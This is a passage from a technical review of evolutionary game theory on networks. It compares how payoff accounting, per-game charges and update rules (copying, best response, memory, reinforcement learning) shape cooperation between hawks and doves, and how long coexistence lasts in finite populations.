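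When games were rare, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though across all the types of game the results looked more like those for averaged payoffs. As games became more frequent, the two networks gave nearly the same results, because something like hubs also emerges on a lattice. A player that happens to play many games builds up a high total payoff, rarely copies anyone and so keeps adding to it. Chance thus creates differences in the number of games played that rival those built into a scale-free network.

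In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation peaked at about ω = 0.5 on lattices and 0.25 on scale-free networks. Results at high ω need some care because rich players almost never update, so the starting mixture has a lasting effect. As ω approaches 1, the share of cooperators stays at its initial 50% regardless of the network.

### Payoffs from a single game

Iyer and Killingback compare payoffs from single games rather than totals or full averages. The computer picks a random player and one of its neighbours, and each plays one game with a randomly drawn neighbour of its own. The first player then copies the second according to the Fermi rule with β = 1. A player's expected payoff equals its average over all neighbours, so a hub gains nothing from having many links. All payoffs are divided by b, which puts them between 0 and 1. The copying probability therefore stays between 27% and 73%, so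 selection is fairly weak.

The simulations followed 10,000 players for 10,000 generations on random regular, scale-free and intermediate networks. The cooperation index, which is the long-run share of cooperators averaged over all values of c/b, gives a single number for comparing networks. The index is 0.614 in a well-mixed population. It was slightly higher on random regular networks than on scale-free ones, the opposite of Santos and Pacheco's ranking. Changing the clustering coefficient of scale-free networks from 0 to 0.5 had almost no effect.

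The average degree mattered most. At r = 0.6, the share of doves fell towards the well-mixed 40% as the average degree rose to 20, and the type of network made little difference. Four real networks followed the same pattern:

| Network | Players | Average degree | Clustering | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in high-energy physics | 4,786 | 5.3 | 0.64 | Well above 0.614 |
| Internet (independently run networks) | 14,966 | 5.4 | 0.36 | Well above 0.614 |
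| Co-authors in astrophysics | 16,910 | 23.2 | 0.68 | Slightly above 0.614 |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 12,968 | 47.5 | 0.27 | Slightly above 0.614 |

The two co-author networks make the best comparison because they have similar clustering and a similar tendency for well-connected authors to work with each other. Cooperation was much higher in the physics network, which has about 5 co-authors per author, than in the astrophysics network, which has about 23.

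The extra doves at r = 0.6 are puzzling, however. For the Fermi rule under weak selection, Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula predicts fewer doves than under random mixing, only 30% on a regular network of degree 4. A likely explanation is whom the two players play. In the theory, a dove and a neighbouring hawk compare payoffs that include the game between them, which favours the hawk. If the two never play each other before the comparison, the weight s in the correction for local competition becomes 0. Doves then settle at

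1 − r + 1/(k − 2),

which at r = 0.6 gives 90% for k = 4 and 46% for k = 20.

Iyer and Killingback's description allows the two players to draw each other, but their other results fit the formula only if the players cannot. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator loses c to give its opponent b, they found that cooperation prevailed if b/c was above about k − 1. The formula gives b/c > k − 1 when s = 0, but when s = 1 cooperation never prevails, whatever the value of b/c. Their threshold in a third game, a coordination game about two rowers, also matches s = 0.

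A replication in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* is consistent with this result. Its players also got their payoffs from one random neighbour, on a scale-free network with an average degree of about 4. With b/c at 6.3, about twice Iyer and Killingback's threshold, everyone defected after a few time steps. The comparison is not exact because the replication used a different copying rule and synchronous updating.

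Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini found fewer doves than 1 − r even on random graphs under the replicator rule. Iyer and Killingback therefore go too far in concluding that the harm to cooperation Hauert and Doebeli found seems to be limited to lattices. The results of Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini may differ from those of Iyer and Killingback because of a single game between the player that copies and the player it copies.

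### When weaker players die sooner

In *Approximating evolutionary dynamics on networks using a Neighbourhood Configuration model* (Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Kiss, 2012), payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. At each step one player dies, with a probability inversely proportional to its fitness, and the offspring of a random neighbour takes its place. Fitness is a constant background of 4 plus the player's average payoff per game. Selection is strong with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, because a hawk surrounded by hawks has a fitness of 1 and is eight times as likely to die as a hawk surrounded by doves, which has a fitness of 8.

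They simulated 400 players, half of them hawks at the start, for 40,000 steps on 100 networks of each kind. On random graphs, fewer neighbours led to a larger majority, as under birth-death updating. With a prize of 4, hawks would make up 40% of a well-mixed population, and their share fell further below this as the average degree decreased. With a prize of 6, their share rose further above the well-mixed level of 60%. The similarity makes sense because in both models competition is between neighbours who have played each other.

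Unequal degrees helped hawks, who did best on scale-free networks. Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues attribute this to fit players on hubs being more likely to survive and reproduce, but that also applies to doves on hubs, so it does not explain why hawks gain. Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues also describe the overall effect of network structure as small. Maciejewski and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could depend on r, with scale-free networks helping whichever strategy is less common.

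With only 400 players, chance could blur such small differences, so Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues also derived equations that group players by strategy and by number of dove and hawk neighbours. The equations agreed very well with the simulations on all three kinds of network and were more accurate than pair approximation, especially where degrees were low or unequal.

### Adding a constant to every game

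Adding the same amount to every payoff in the game doesn't change the differences between players' average payoffs. When payoffs are summed, however, a hub with 40 neighbours receives the extra amount 40 times and a player with two neighbours receives it twice, so the difference between their totals changes.

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, worked out the effect on Santos and Pacheco's copying rule. Adding a to every payoff changes the probability that player x copies player y by

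a × (k_y − k_x) / (D × k),

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff in one game and k is the larger of the two degrees. (The formula applies as long as y still has the higher total.) The change is zero when both players have the same degree. Maciejewski and colleagues write that adding a constant merely changes everyone's baseline fitness. This is true if each player receives the constant once, but not if players receive it in every game and sum their payoffs.

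The same problem separates Hawk-Dove from Snowdrift, because only Hawk-Dove needs an added constant to reach the common form. Simple arithmetic shows how large it is. Subtracting 1 − r from each payoff in the common form and multiplying by C/2 gives back the original Hawk-Dove payoffs:

| A player's encounter | Common form | After subtracting 1 − r | After multiplying by C/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk meets dove | 1 + r | 2r | G |
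| Dove meets dove | 1 | r | G/2 |
| Dove meets hawk | 1 − r | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk meets hawk | 0 | −(1 − r) | (G − C)/2 |

The original Hawk-Dove game is Snowdrift with a charge of 1 − r for each game played. On a scale-free network with summed payoffs, this charge reduces hubs' payoffs the most, so the two games are no longer equivalent.

The charge reduces the support that hubs give doves. At r = 0.6 in the common form, a dove hub surrounded by 40 hawks earns 16, which is enough to attract followers. With the Hawk-Dove payoffs, the same hub earns nothing. A neighbouring hawk whose only other neighbour is a hawk earns 0.8, so it has no reason to copy the hub. Dove hubs in the original game therefore need some dove neighbours from the start, much like cooperating hubs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

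Yet hubs keep some of their advantage. At the well-mixed equilibrium, the average payoff per game is 1 − r² in the common form and r(1 − r) in the original Hawk-Dove game. At r = 0.6 these are 0.64 and 0.24, so playing more games still raises a hub's total payoff in the original game, but by less than in the common form.

Luthi and colleagues tested how adding a constant to the payoff of every game affects cooperation. They simulated Hawk-Dove games with 4,900 players on lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks, all with an average degree of about 4, and summed each player's payoffs. When they subtracted 1 from the payoff of every game, cooperation on scale-free networks fell below its level on lattices. When they added 1, cooperation was no higher on scale-free networks than on random graphs, and the results varied widely from run to run.

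Adding 1 to every payoff harms cooperation because it makes hawk hubs richer as well as dove hubs. A hawk hub normally earns nothing once all its neighbours have become hawks. With a bonus of 1 per game, a hub with 40 neighbours still earns 40, far more than any neighbour with two links. It then no longer copies small neighbours, and the outcome depends more on which strategy the hubs happened to start with. This would also explain why, when Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci added 5 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with mass defection.

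Luthi and colleagues proposed a third way to count payoffs, which removes the dependence on constants without averaging. A player subtracts the most it could have guaranteed itself, whatever the opponent did, from each game's payoff and then sums the results. In Hawk-Dove, the safe choice is dove, which earns at least S, so players subtract S. An added constant raises the payoff and S by the same amount, so it cancels out.

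In the common form, S is 1 − r, so the third way of counting payoffs restores the original Hawk-Dove payoffs, apart from their scale, in every version of the game. On scale-free networks, it produced somewhat similar cooperation to ordinary summed payoffs, but less of it. This is fairly direct evidence that hubs still help doves in the original game, though less than in Snowdrift. Luthi and colleagues also changed the divisor in the copying rule, so their results may not carry over exactly to Santos and Pacheco's model.

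### Charging for each game

Masuda treats the constant as the effort of keeping up a social contact. His model subtracts a charge h from a player's payoff for every game and sums what remains. He ran it for 5,000 generations with Santos and Pacheco's copying rule.

As expected, the charge made no difference on random regular networks. On scale-free networks, doves in Snowdrift kept their advantage only if h was close to zero or negative. At about h = 1 the advantage was gone, although cooperation fell less than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Above about h = 2, the share of doves hardly depended on r.

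In Masuda's Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, with T = 1.5 and S = P = 0, players with more neighbours earned more as long as h was below about 0.24. Above that value, they earned less and changed strategy more often than players with few neighbours. At high h, the players with few links did best only because they played, and lost, less often. Some of them kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. The simulations ended long before that, so the share of cooperators stayed near the initial 50%. Masuda therefore calls the apparent advantage of scale-free networks at high h spurious.

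In his Snowdrift game, shovelling costs 1. Converting to the common form divides every payoff by b − c/2, which equals 1/(2r) in his units, so his charge h becomes 2rh. At r = 0.6, a charge of h = 1 becomes 1.2. A dove earns only 1 against another dove, so even a dove hub with only dove neighbours loses 0.2 per game.

The following table applies the different ways of calculating payoffs to four players at r = 0.6. All values are in the units of the common form.

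| Player | Summed, no charge | Summed, original Hawk-Dove (charge 0.4) | Summed, h = 1 (charge 1.2) | Averaged, no charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove hub with 36 doves and 4 hawks | 37.6 | 21.6 | −10.4 | 0.94 |
| Hawk hub with 4 doves and 36 hawks | 6.4 | −9.6 | −41.6 | 0.16 |
| Hawk with 4 doves | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| Hawk with 2 hawks | 0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | 0 |

The dove hub has the highest payoff in the first two columns. With h = 1, it earns less than a hawk with two hawk neighbours, which does badly in each game but plays only two. With averaged payoffs, the hub earns more than that hawk but less than the hawk with four dove neighbours.

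On Masuda's scale, the same conversion puts the original Hawk-Dove game's charge of 1 − r at h = (1 − r)/(2r). This is 0.33 at r = 0.6, 0.5 at r = 0.5, 1 at r = 1/3 and 2 at r = 0.2. By his rough limits, scale-free networks would give doves in the original game no advantage at about r = 1/3, and at most part of their Snowdrift advantage at higher r. The limits are less reliable at low r, where the same h is a much smaller charge relative to the other payoffs. Doves are also already a large majority there, so a network can add little.

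Santos and Pacheco's result that doves dominate scale-free networks over the whole range of r therefore applies to Snowdrift. It does not automatically extend to the Hawk-Dove game, in which animals fight over a prize, even though both games have the same equilibrium in a well-mixed population.

### Which accounting fits a real population

Summed and averaged payoffs are both still in use. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026), whose games include Snowdrift, bases fitness on a player's total payoff. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) divides the total by the combined weight of a player's links. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) analyses both methods and describes the total as more intuitive for real systems.

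Summing payoffs is the natural choice when they accumulate, as injuries and money do. An animal with six neighbours can be hurt in six contests, and dividing its injuries by six would make little biological sense. Luthi and colleagues add that people with many contacts have managed to establish and keep them, perhaps through better social skills, so a model should let them benefit. Someone looking for a successful neighbour to imitate may also find total wealth easier to see than earnings per encounter.

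Averaging payoffs fits better when players have limited time to interact. A person with 200 contacts probably sees each of them less often than a person with five does. If everyone plays the same number of games, totals and averages rank players identically, and hubs have no advantage.

Many populations probably lie somewhere between summing and averaging. Maciejewski and colleagues model players who each start the same number of games with random neighbours and also play in the games their neighbours start. If neighbours' degrees are unrelated, the expected number of games for a player with k neighbours is proportional to 1 + k/(average degree). With an average degree of 4, a hub with 40 neighbours plays about 7 times as many games as a player with two neighbours, compared with 20 times as many if everyone plays every neighbour once.

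*Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations* (2016) justifies averaging with the common argument that links are costly to maintain, and Luthi and colleagues say that averaging roughly captures such costs. But Masuda's charge models a fixed cost per link better. A high enough charge leaves hubs worse off than everyone else, whereas averaging only removes the benefit of playing more games, so a hub whose games go well still has a good average.

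Choosing to sum or average payoffs does not change every result. *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, in which players face a mixture of different games, reports qualitatively the same findings with totals and averages on lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks. For Snowdrift on scale-free networks, though, there is strong evidence that the choice matters. A modeller who sums payoffs also has to decide what a payoff of zero means. In the original Hawk-Dove game, a dove that retreats from a hawk gets zero, as if the two had never met, whereas a Snowdrift driver who clears the road alone still gains b − c. If retreating costs time or energy, the payoff should be negative, and having many neighbours becomes even less of an advantage.

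## Players who respond, remember or learn instead of copying

Summed and averaged payoffs give different results because players who copy compare their own payoffs with those of others. Players can instead work out the best reply to their neighbours, or learn from experience which strategy gives the higher payoff. Under these rules, a successful strategy no longer spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and hubs lose the influence they had when others copied them.

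### The best reply to the neighbours

Under myopic best response, a player switches to whichever strategy would earn it more against its neighbours' current strategies. The rule is myopic because the player assumes its neighbours will not change strategy. The player must know the game's payoffs and its neighbours' strategies, but not what they earn.

Suppose that n of a player's k neighbours are doves. The player would earn n + (k − n)(1 − r) as a dove and n(1 + r) as a hawk. The difference is k(1 − r) − n, so it should be a dove if

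n < k(1 − r)

and a hawk if n is above this threshold. At r = 0.6, a player with four neighbours should be a dove if at most one of them is a dove. With eight neighbours, the limit is three.

Averaging divides the payoffs of both strategies by k, the number of games the player plays, so it doesn't change the threshold. A charge for each game doesn't change it either, because the player plays k games whichever strategy it chooses. The original Hawk-Dove game and Snowdrift are therefore equivalent again, even on networks with hubs.

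A hub no longer keeps its strategy just because its total payoff is high. At r = 0.6, a dove hub with 36 dove and 4 hawk neighbours becomes a hawk, which raises its total from 37.6 to 57.6. A hawk hub with 4 dove and 36 hawk neighbours becomes a dove and earns 18.4 instead of 6.4.

Copying destroys a chessboard pattern of alternating hawks and doves, whereas the pattern is stable under best response at every r between 0 and 1. With four neighbours each, every hawk meets only doves and earns 1.6 per game, while every dove meets only hawks and earns 0.4. Under the replicator rule, a dove that looks at a neighbouring hawk has a 75% chance of copying it, and then earns nothing because all its neighbours are hawks too. A dove that chooses its best reply stays a dove and continues to earn 0.4 per game.

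Players may also choose the worse reply by mistake. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* examines Snowdrift players with varying sensitivity to payoffs, in pairs rather than on a network. In its example, two players with a sensitivity of 2 made opposite choices in 63% of rounds, compared with 91% when both had a sensitivity of 16. On a network, summing payoffs would make hubs less prone to such mistakes, because their two options usually differ by more points, but it would still give their neighbours no reason to imitate them.

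### Steps on the lattice

In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues (2005) repeated Hauert and Doebeli's lattice study with best response instead of copying. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid with four or eight neighbours each and made a random half of them doves. Players reconsidered one at a time, and a player that would do better with the other strategy switched with probability p. Varying p between 0.001 and 1 affected only how quickly the population settled.

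The share of doves fell in steps as r rose, at multiples of 1/4 with four neighbours and 1/8 with eight, because a player can only have a whole number of dove neighbours. For example, when r is between 4/8 and 5/8, a player with eight neighbours should be a dove if three of them are doves and a hawk if four are.

Doves survived over the whole range of r, whereas under the replicator rule they die out on the eight-neighbour lattice at about r = 0.78. A hawk with no dove neighbours always gains by becoming a dove, so every hawk in a settled population has at least one dove next to it. On the eight-neighbour lattice, this requires at least one player in nine to be a dove. Above r = 7/8, two doves cannot remain neighbours, so at most a quarter of the players can be doves. Random mixing would leave fewer than 12.5% doves in this range, and almost none as r approaches 1.

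The lattice had fewer doves than a well-mixed population at low r and more at high r. With eight neighbours, Sysi-Aho and colleagues found about 70% doves at r = 0.2 and 30% at r = 0.8, compared with 80% and 20% in a well-mixed population.

They also derived limits that apply to any settled lattice population. On average, at most a share 1 − r of a dove's neighbours are doves, and at least that share of a hawk's neighbours are. Counting links then gives

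(1 − r)/(2 − r) ≤ x ≤ 1/(1 + r),

where x is the share of doves. At r = 0.6, this allows anything from 29% to 62.5%. By looking for small blocks of doves and hawks that could tile the eight-neighbour grid, they narrowed the range to between 44% and 50%, and the simulations stayed within it. The well-mixed share is 40%.

Average payoffs also rise. At r = 0.6, every hawk on the settled eight-neighbour lattice has at least four dove neighbours. At least 44% of players are doves, so at most 28% of links connect two hawks, and the average payoff is at least 0.72 per game, compared with 0.64 under random mixing.

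In the simulations, players settled into irregular mixtures rather than the regular blocks. These mixtures differed from run to run, most of all near r = 0.5. A plausible reason is that more arrangements are possible there. There are 70 ways to place four doves among eight neighbours, but only eight ways to place one.

### Does the network still matter?

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) reproduced the results of both lattice studies. The studies disagree because Hauert and Doebeli's players copied, while those of Sysi-Aho and colleagues responded. Roca and colleagues call the comparison "basically meaningless" because of this difference, but it is useful because the lattice, the game and the starting mixture were the same, so it isolates the effect of the update rule.

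They then applied best response to random regular networks, ordinary random graphs, small-world networks and two kinds of scale-free network. When half the players started as doves, the network had almost no effect beyond slight differences in the steps. Asynchronous updating, a lower p and runs ten times as long gave the same results. Averaged over all Snowdrift games, the share of doves was the same as in a well-mixed population.

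This average is weaker evidence than it appears, because a symmetry of the rule guarantees it. If hawks and doves are swapped and r becomes 1 − r, each player faces the same decision with the names exchanged. Starting from a half-and-half mixture, the expected share of doves at r = 0.2 therefore equals the expected share of hawks at r = 0.8. Averaged over the whole range of r, the share of doves is 50% on any network, however strongly the network affects it at a particular r.

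Roca and colleagues suggest that real economic agents behave more like best responders than imitators, so the network may matter less in economic life than in copying models. In their simulations, best response removes most of the differences that copying produces between networks. However, near r = 1 at least one player in nine on the lattice is a dove, far above the share in a well-mixed population, so the network still matters there.

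### Remembering the best reply

Best response uses only the neighbours' present strategies. In *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks*, players also use earlier rounds. After each round, a player works out which strategy would have earned more against its neighbours. It remembers the last M answers and plays dove in the next round with a probability equal to the share of those answers that were "dove".

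Because everyone updates at the same time, the share of doves swings widely and never settles when M is 1. In an area full of hawks, every player's best reply is dove, so they all switch together, then all switch back one round later. Longer memories prevent these swings, as does a switching probability below 1 in the plain best-response model.

On lattices of 10,000 players, memory did not move the steps but did change the share of doves on each one. With four neighbours and r below 0.5, longer memories meant fewer doves. With eight neighbours, the effect had no consistent pattern. The share was highest at M = 5 on one step and lowest at M = 23 on another.

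The results on scale-free networks with an average degree of 4 are more surprising, because the share of doves was low at r = 0.1 and peaked at r = 0.49, even though a higher r makes being a hawk more attractive. At r = 0.1, doves held almost all the hubs, while most players with few links were hawks. This pattern had reversed at the peak, where hawks held most hubs and most players with few links were doves.

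The best-reply threshold explains the reversal. A hub with 40 neighbours should be a hawk at r = 0.1 only if more than 36 of them are doves. At r = 0.49, 21 doves are enough, so hubs become hawks much more easily. At either value of r, a player with two neighbours should be a hawk only if both are doves, so one neighbouring hawk hub is enough to make it a dove. Since most players have few links, turning a few hubs into hawks can raise the overall share of doves.

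| Player | Should be a hawk at r = 0.1 if | At r = 0.49 if | At r = 0.51 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with 40 neighbours | at least 37 are doves | at least 21 are doves | at least 20 are doves |
| Player with two neighbours | both are doves | both are doves | at least one is a dove |

The share of doves drops suddenly just above r = 0.5, where the rule changes for players with two neighbours. A similar change for players with three neighbours explains another drop near r = 1/3. When players average eight neighbours, very few have only two or three, and the share of doves peaks at a much lower r, 0.16.

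*Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* concludes that encouraging selfish behaviour to the right degree can maximize cooperation. Cooperation does rise, but it starts from a level that is very low compared with the 90% doves that random mixing would give at r = 0.1. The results also have the same symmetry as plain best response, so the high share of doves at r = 0.49 implies an equally high share of hawks at r = 0.51. This symmetry also means that lattices promote cooperation under this rule for only part of the range of r, because every gain at one r comes with an equal loss at 1 − r.

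These results are hard to reconcile with Roca and colleagues' finding that scale-free networks make almost no difference. Memory may explain the discrepancy, but the threshold argument does not depend on memory, so plain best response should also turn many players with few links into hawks at r = 0.1.

### An individual way out

Real players may be able to avoid the dilemma. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, by Hirofumi Takesue, adds a third option to Snowdrift, called the individual solution. A player that chooses it bears a cost c_I and gets the full benefit b whatever its partner does, but does not help the partner. In this version, clearing the snow costs 2c in total, or c each if two players share the work. The individual solution costs more than sharing the work but less than clearing the road alone (c < c_I < 2c).

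Takesue simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and then on a ring with two neighbours, on a lattice with eight, and in a well-mixed population. One random player at a time chose to cooperate, defect or use the individual solution, usually picking the option with the highest payoff. Depending on b and c_I, the square lattice ended with only the individual solution, with all three strategies, or with cooperators and defectors.

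Everyone choosing the individual solution is stable, since a player with no cooperating neighbours cannot do better. Cooperation can take hold if a player with just one cooperating neighbour finds it best to cooperate too. With k neighbours, such a player clears the road alone in k − 1 games and shares the work in one. Two conditions follow:

- Cooperation beats the individual solution if c_I > (2k − 1)c/k.
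- Cooperation beats defection if b > (2k − 1)c/(k − 1).

In this version of the game, r equals c/(b − c), so the second condition is r < (k − 1)/k. This is the best-reply threshold for a player with one cooperating neighbour.

| Neighbours | Minimum cost of the individual solution | Minimum benefit | Equivalent limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5c | 3c | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.75c | 2.33c | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.875c | 2.14c | 0.875 |

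A small neighbourhood therefore both helps and hurts cooperation. If a player has only two neighbours, one cooperating neighbour shares the work in half of the player's games, so cooperation can compete with an individual solution that takes fairly little effort. But the player can also gain by defecting against that neighbour in half of the games, so cooperation requires a larger benefit from getting home.

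The simulations mostly matched these limits, and rewiring up to 15% of the links did not change them. But with four neighbours and b above 3c, cooperation could survive even when the individual solution cost less than the calculated minimum. The limits also failed for well-mixed populations, where one cooperating partner makes almost no difference to a player's average payoff.

When the benefit was large enough, the individual solution almost disappeared from the lattices. With c_I = 1.85c, this happened above b = 5c on the lattice with four neighbours and above b = 2.6c on the one with eight. On the ring, about a quarter of players kept using the individual solution even at large b, because a single random change could leave a cooperator without cooperating neighbours.

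Best response supported cooperation less than copying did when benefits were small. Takesue contrasts this result with an earlier study of the same game, in which placing copying players on a network let cooperators survive under a wider range of conditions. Players who respond sensibly to their neighbours can thus all get stuck using an individual solution, although sharing the work would take less effort.

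### Aspirations and trial and error

A player that knows too little about the game to calculate its best reply can instead decide whether to change its strategy by comparing its payoff with a target. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) defines this rule, called aspiration dynamics, with the same target for all players. Whether players add up or average their payoffs matters under this rule too. At r = 0.6, a dove hub surrounded by 40 hawks earns a total of 16, which would meet a target of 5 that a player with two neighbours could never reach. With averaged payoffs, the same hub earns only 0.4. Even when the hub meets its target, its strategy does not spread to its neighbours, because players do not copy each other under this rule.

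*Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016) tested a related rule, with targets based on the average payoff nearby. Under this rule, scale-free networks did not produce the extra cooperation that they do when players copy each other and sum their payoffs.

Reinforcement learning lets players discover good strategies by trial and error. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, used a common form called Q-learning. Each player keeps a table of how valuable dove and hawk seem in each situation, defined by its own last move and the number of neighbours that last played dove. It chooses the option with the higher value, except for a random choice 1% of the time. It then updates the value Q of the option it used:

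new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (average payoff + γ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future payoffs count.

The simulations placed 10,000 players on lattices with four, six or eight neighbours. As r rose, the share of doves again had nearly flat stretches, on which most players belonged to regular patterns of doves and hawks. Ding and colleagues calculated when a pattern recovers from a single random move. If a dove in the pattern has m dove neighbours and a hawk has n, the pattern is stable for

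(k − n + α)/(k − α) ≤ r ≤ (k − m)/(k − α).

As α approaches zero, these become the limits for best response. Slow learners who start with no knowledge of the payoffs can therefore settle into the same arrangements as players who calculate their best reply. The formula gives the following ranges for α = 0.1.

| Neighbours | Doves to hawks in the pattern | Stable range of r |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1:1 | 0.03 to 1 |
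| 6 | 2:1 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| 6 | 1:2 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 8 | 3:1 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| 8 | 1:1 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
| 8 | 1:3 | 0.77 to 1 |

At r = 0.6, the patterns have 50% doves with four neighbours, 33% with six and 50% with eight, so the geometry of the lattice determines whether doves are more or less common than the 40% found in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours, players can form a chessboard in which all of a player's neighbours use the other strategy. The other two lattices contain triangles, in which at least two of the three players must use the same strategy.

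The simulations broadly confirmed these ranges when players learned slowly and gave little weight to the future. At α = 0.9, regular patterns did not grow on the lattices with triangles. When γ and r were both high, disordered areas took up much of the lattice. This departure from the calculation probably arises because the calculation assumes short-sighted players.

Takesue suggests that spatial patterns could show how players update, since best response produces chessboard patterns and reinforcement learning often produces compact clusters of cooperators. This test is unreliable for Snowdrift, where Ding and colleagues found that learners and best responders can produce almost the same patterns.

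Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of Snowdrift. They found that cooperation on scale-free networks was highest among players with four neighbours and close to zero among hubs. They attribute the decline to information overload, because a hub's table contains too many situations for the hub to learn well. Overload may explain the erratic behaviour of players with moderately many neighbours, but it is less convincing for hubs, which defected persistently. This mechanism also differs from the one in memory-based Snowdrift, where hawk hubs give their neighbours a direct reason to be doves.

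### When strategies no longer spread by contact

Copying makes neighbours more alike, while best response in Hawk-Dove makes them more different. Under best response, doves can therefore survive without clustering together. A hub also pushes its neighbours towards the opposite strategy, so a dove hub doesn't turn its neighbours into doves, which weakens the main argument that hubs promote cooperation.

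A strategy can also return after it has disappeared, because any player gains by becoming a hawk in a group of doves or a dove in a group of hawks. Even when two players are linked only to each other, one stays a dove and the other a hawk, whereas under the replicator rule both would end up as hawks. Deleting hubs to break a network into isolated pieces, as Perc did, therefore could not eliminate doves from any piece with at least two players.

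Sysi-Aho and colleagues recommend choosing an update rule that suits the population. Best response and learning are plausible for people or animals that can change their behaviour within a lifetime, but they make little sense when strategies are inherited, because an individual cannot then change its strategy when its neighbours change theirs.

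## Chance, takeover and waiting times in finite populations

Unlike players who choose their best reply, players who copy or inherit strategies cannot bring back one that has disappeared, except through mutation or a copying mistake. Coexistence in a finite population of such players is therefore temporary. The share of doves fluctuates by chance until eventually either the doves or the hawks disappear.

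The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy takes over the whole population when it starts with a single player. If payoffs make no difference, it averages 1/N over all starting positions, where N is the number of players. The absorption time is the average number of steps until only one strategy remains, whichever it is. The fixation time is the same average taken only over runs in which the strategy that started with a single player takes over. It is usually longer, because most strategies that fail to take over die out early.

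In Hawk-Dove, payoffs work against a takeover, since the rarer strategy earns more. A large population therefore stays close to its balance of doves and hawks until an unusually large fluctuation ends the coexistence. Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable. Sabsovich, Mobilia and Assaf (2017), in *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs*, give the waiting time under weak selection. In a well-mixed population, its logarithm is roughly proportional to

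selection strength × N × (share of the rarer strategy)².

The waiting time thus grows exponentially with N, and doubling the population squares the exponential part. Coexistence lasts longest near r = 0.5, where both strategies are far from extinction. At r = 0.9, doves make up 10% of the population, and the logarithm of the waiting time is one-sixteenth of its value at r = 0.6.

### The centre and the leaves

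The star, in which one centre is joined to n leaves, is the simplest network with very unequal degrees. Maciejewski and colleagues use the smallest star, a line of three players, to show how the order of birth and death affects the centre when payoffs make no difference.

In a line of three players under birth-death updating, each player reproduces in a third of the steps. The end players' offspring can only replace the centre player, so the centre player is replaced in two thirds of the steps and each end player in one sixth. Under death-birth updating, one of the end players dies in two thirds of the steps, and the centre player's offspring always fills the gap. Each end player's offspring replaces the centre player in only one sixth of the steps.

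Brewster and colleagues' formulas convert these differences into takeover probabilities. The table also gives these probabilities for a star network with 60 leaves.

| Update rule | Centre, 2 leaves | Each leaf, 2 leaves | Centre, 60 leaves | Each leaf, 60 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 20% | 40% | 0.03% | 1.67% |
| Death-birth | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.83% |
| Equal mixture | 33% | 33% | 1.64% | 1.64% |

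On a star, takeover chances are most sensitive to the mix of birth-death and death-birth steps when nearly all steps are death-birth. With 60 leaves, making one step in ten a birth-death step lowers the chance that a type starting at the centre takes over from 50% to about 12%. Real populations probably mix the two rules to some extent, so results for pure death-birth updating on networks with large hubs may not hold for them. However, Brewster and colleagues assume that each type has a constant fitness, whereas a hawk's fitness depends on its neighbours.

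### A single hawk on a star

Broom, Hadjichrysanthou and Rychtář (2010), in *Evolutionary games on graphs and the speed of the evolutionary process*, studied the Hawk-Dove game on a star, a ring and a complete graph, where every player is linked to every other. They used birth-death updating, averaged payoffs and up to 60 players. The prize and each player's background fitness were both 5. Fitness was therefore 10 for a hawk against a dove, 5 for a dove against a hawk, 7.5 for each of two doves and (15 − C)/2 for each of two hawks.

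They looked closely at injury costs of 2 and 13. At a cost of 2, fighting is always worthwhile, so only the cost of 13 gives a true Hawk-Dove game. That cost corresponds to r = 0.38, at which a well-mixed population would be 62% doves. Their formulas for large populations give the following chances that a single hawk takes over a population of doves.

| Injury cost | r | Star | Ring | Complete graph |
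|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 62.5% | 10.6% | 25% |
| 13 | 0.38 | 62.5% | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

At r = 0.38, a single dove among hawks would eventually take over a large complete graph about 80% of the time, but its chance of taking over a large star is close to zero.

Hawks do well on the star because those on the leaves never fight each other. They meet only the centre, which changes hands constantly. A leaf can change strategy only when the centre reproduces, so hawks gain leaves on balance if

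10 × (a hawk centre's fitness) > 5 × (a dove centre's fitness).

The 10 is the fitness of a leaf hawk when a dove holds the centre, which determines how quickly hawks retake the centre. The 5 is the fitness of a leaf dove when a hawk holds the centre. At an injury cost of 13, the condition holds until hawks occupy about 81% of the leaves, compared with 38% of a well-mixed population. At that level, chance is much more likely to remove the last dove than the last hawk.

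The injury cost does not affect the 62.5% because whether a newcomer takes over is usually settled while hawks are rare and seldom fight. Background fitness matters more because, without it, a dove next to a hawk centre has zero fitness and can never reproduce.

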